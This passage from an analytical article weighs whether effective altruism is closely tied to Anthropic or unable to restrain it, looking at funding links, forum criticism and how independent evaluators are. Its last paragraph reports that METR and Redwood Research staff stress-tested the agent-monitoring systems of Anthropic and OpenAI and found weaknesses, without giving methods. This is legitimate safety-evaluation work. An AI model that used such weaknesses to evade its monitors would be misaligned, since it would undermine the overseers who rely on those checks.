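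The statement is about one company and contains no accusation against effective altruism. It supports Williams's argument only if one accepts that the movement is closely tied to Anthropic. It is also not an independent second source, because the Center for AI Safety publishes AI Frontiers. The centre's ties are awkward for both sides. Open Philanthropy was its main funder, yet the centre organised a public attack on the company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

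Effective altruists have also attacked Anthropic on their own forum. *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the company's governance weak and accuses it of trying to weaken or kill safety rules in Europe, California and New York. A movement that had simply become an arm of the company would be unlikely to publish such posts or to fund Encode. This does not prove that the movement could restrain Anthropic, however, since a forum post does the company little harm.

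### Whether both charges can be true

In their simplest forms the two charges conflict, because a movement cannot both force AI companies to slow down and be unable to restrain them. But weaker versions of both could be true. Effective altruists might have a lot of influence over evaluators while being heavily influenced by Anthropic themselves. Evaluators would then tend to be alarmed about AI in general but lenient towards Anthropic.

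This can be tested, because METR also examines Anthropic's competitors. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent and also found new weaknesses. Two exercises are far too few to settle the matter, and the systems may have differed in quality. If METR published a dozen such tests under the same terms, a consistent gap in Anthropic's favour would be worth investigating, especially if other evaluators repeated the tests and did not find it.
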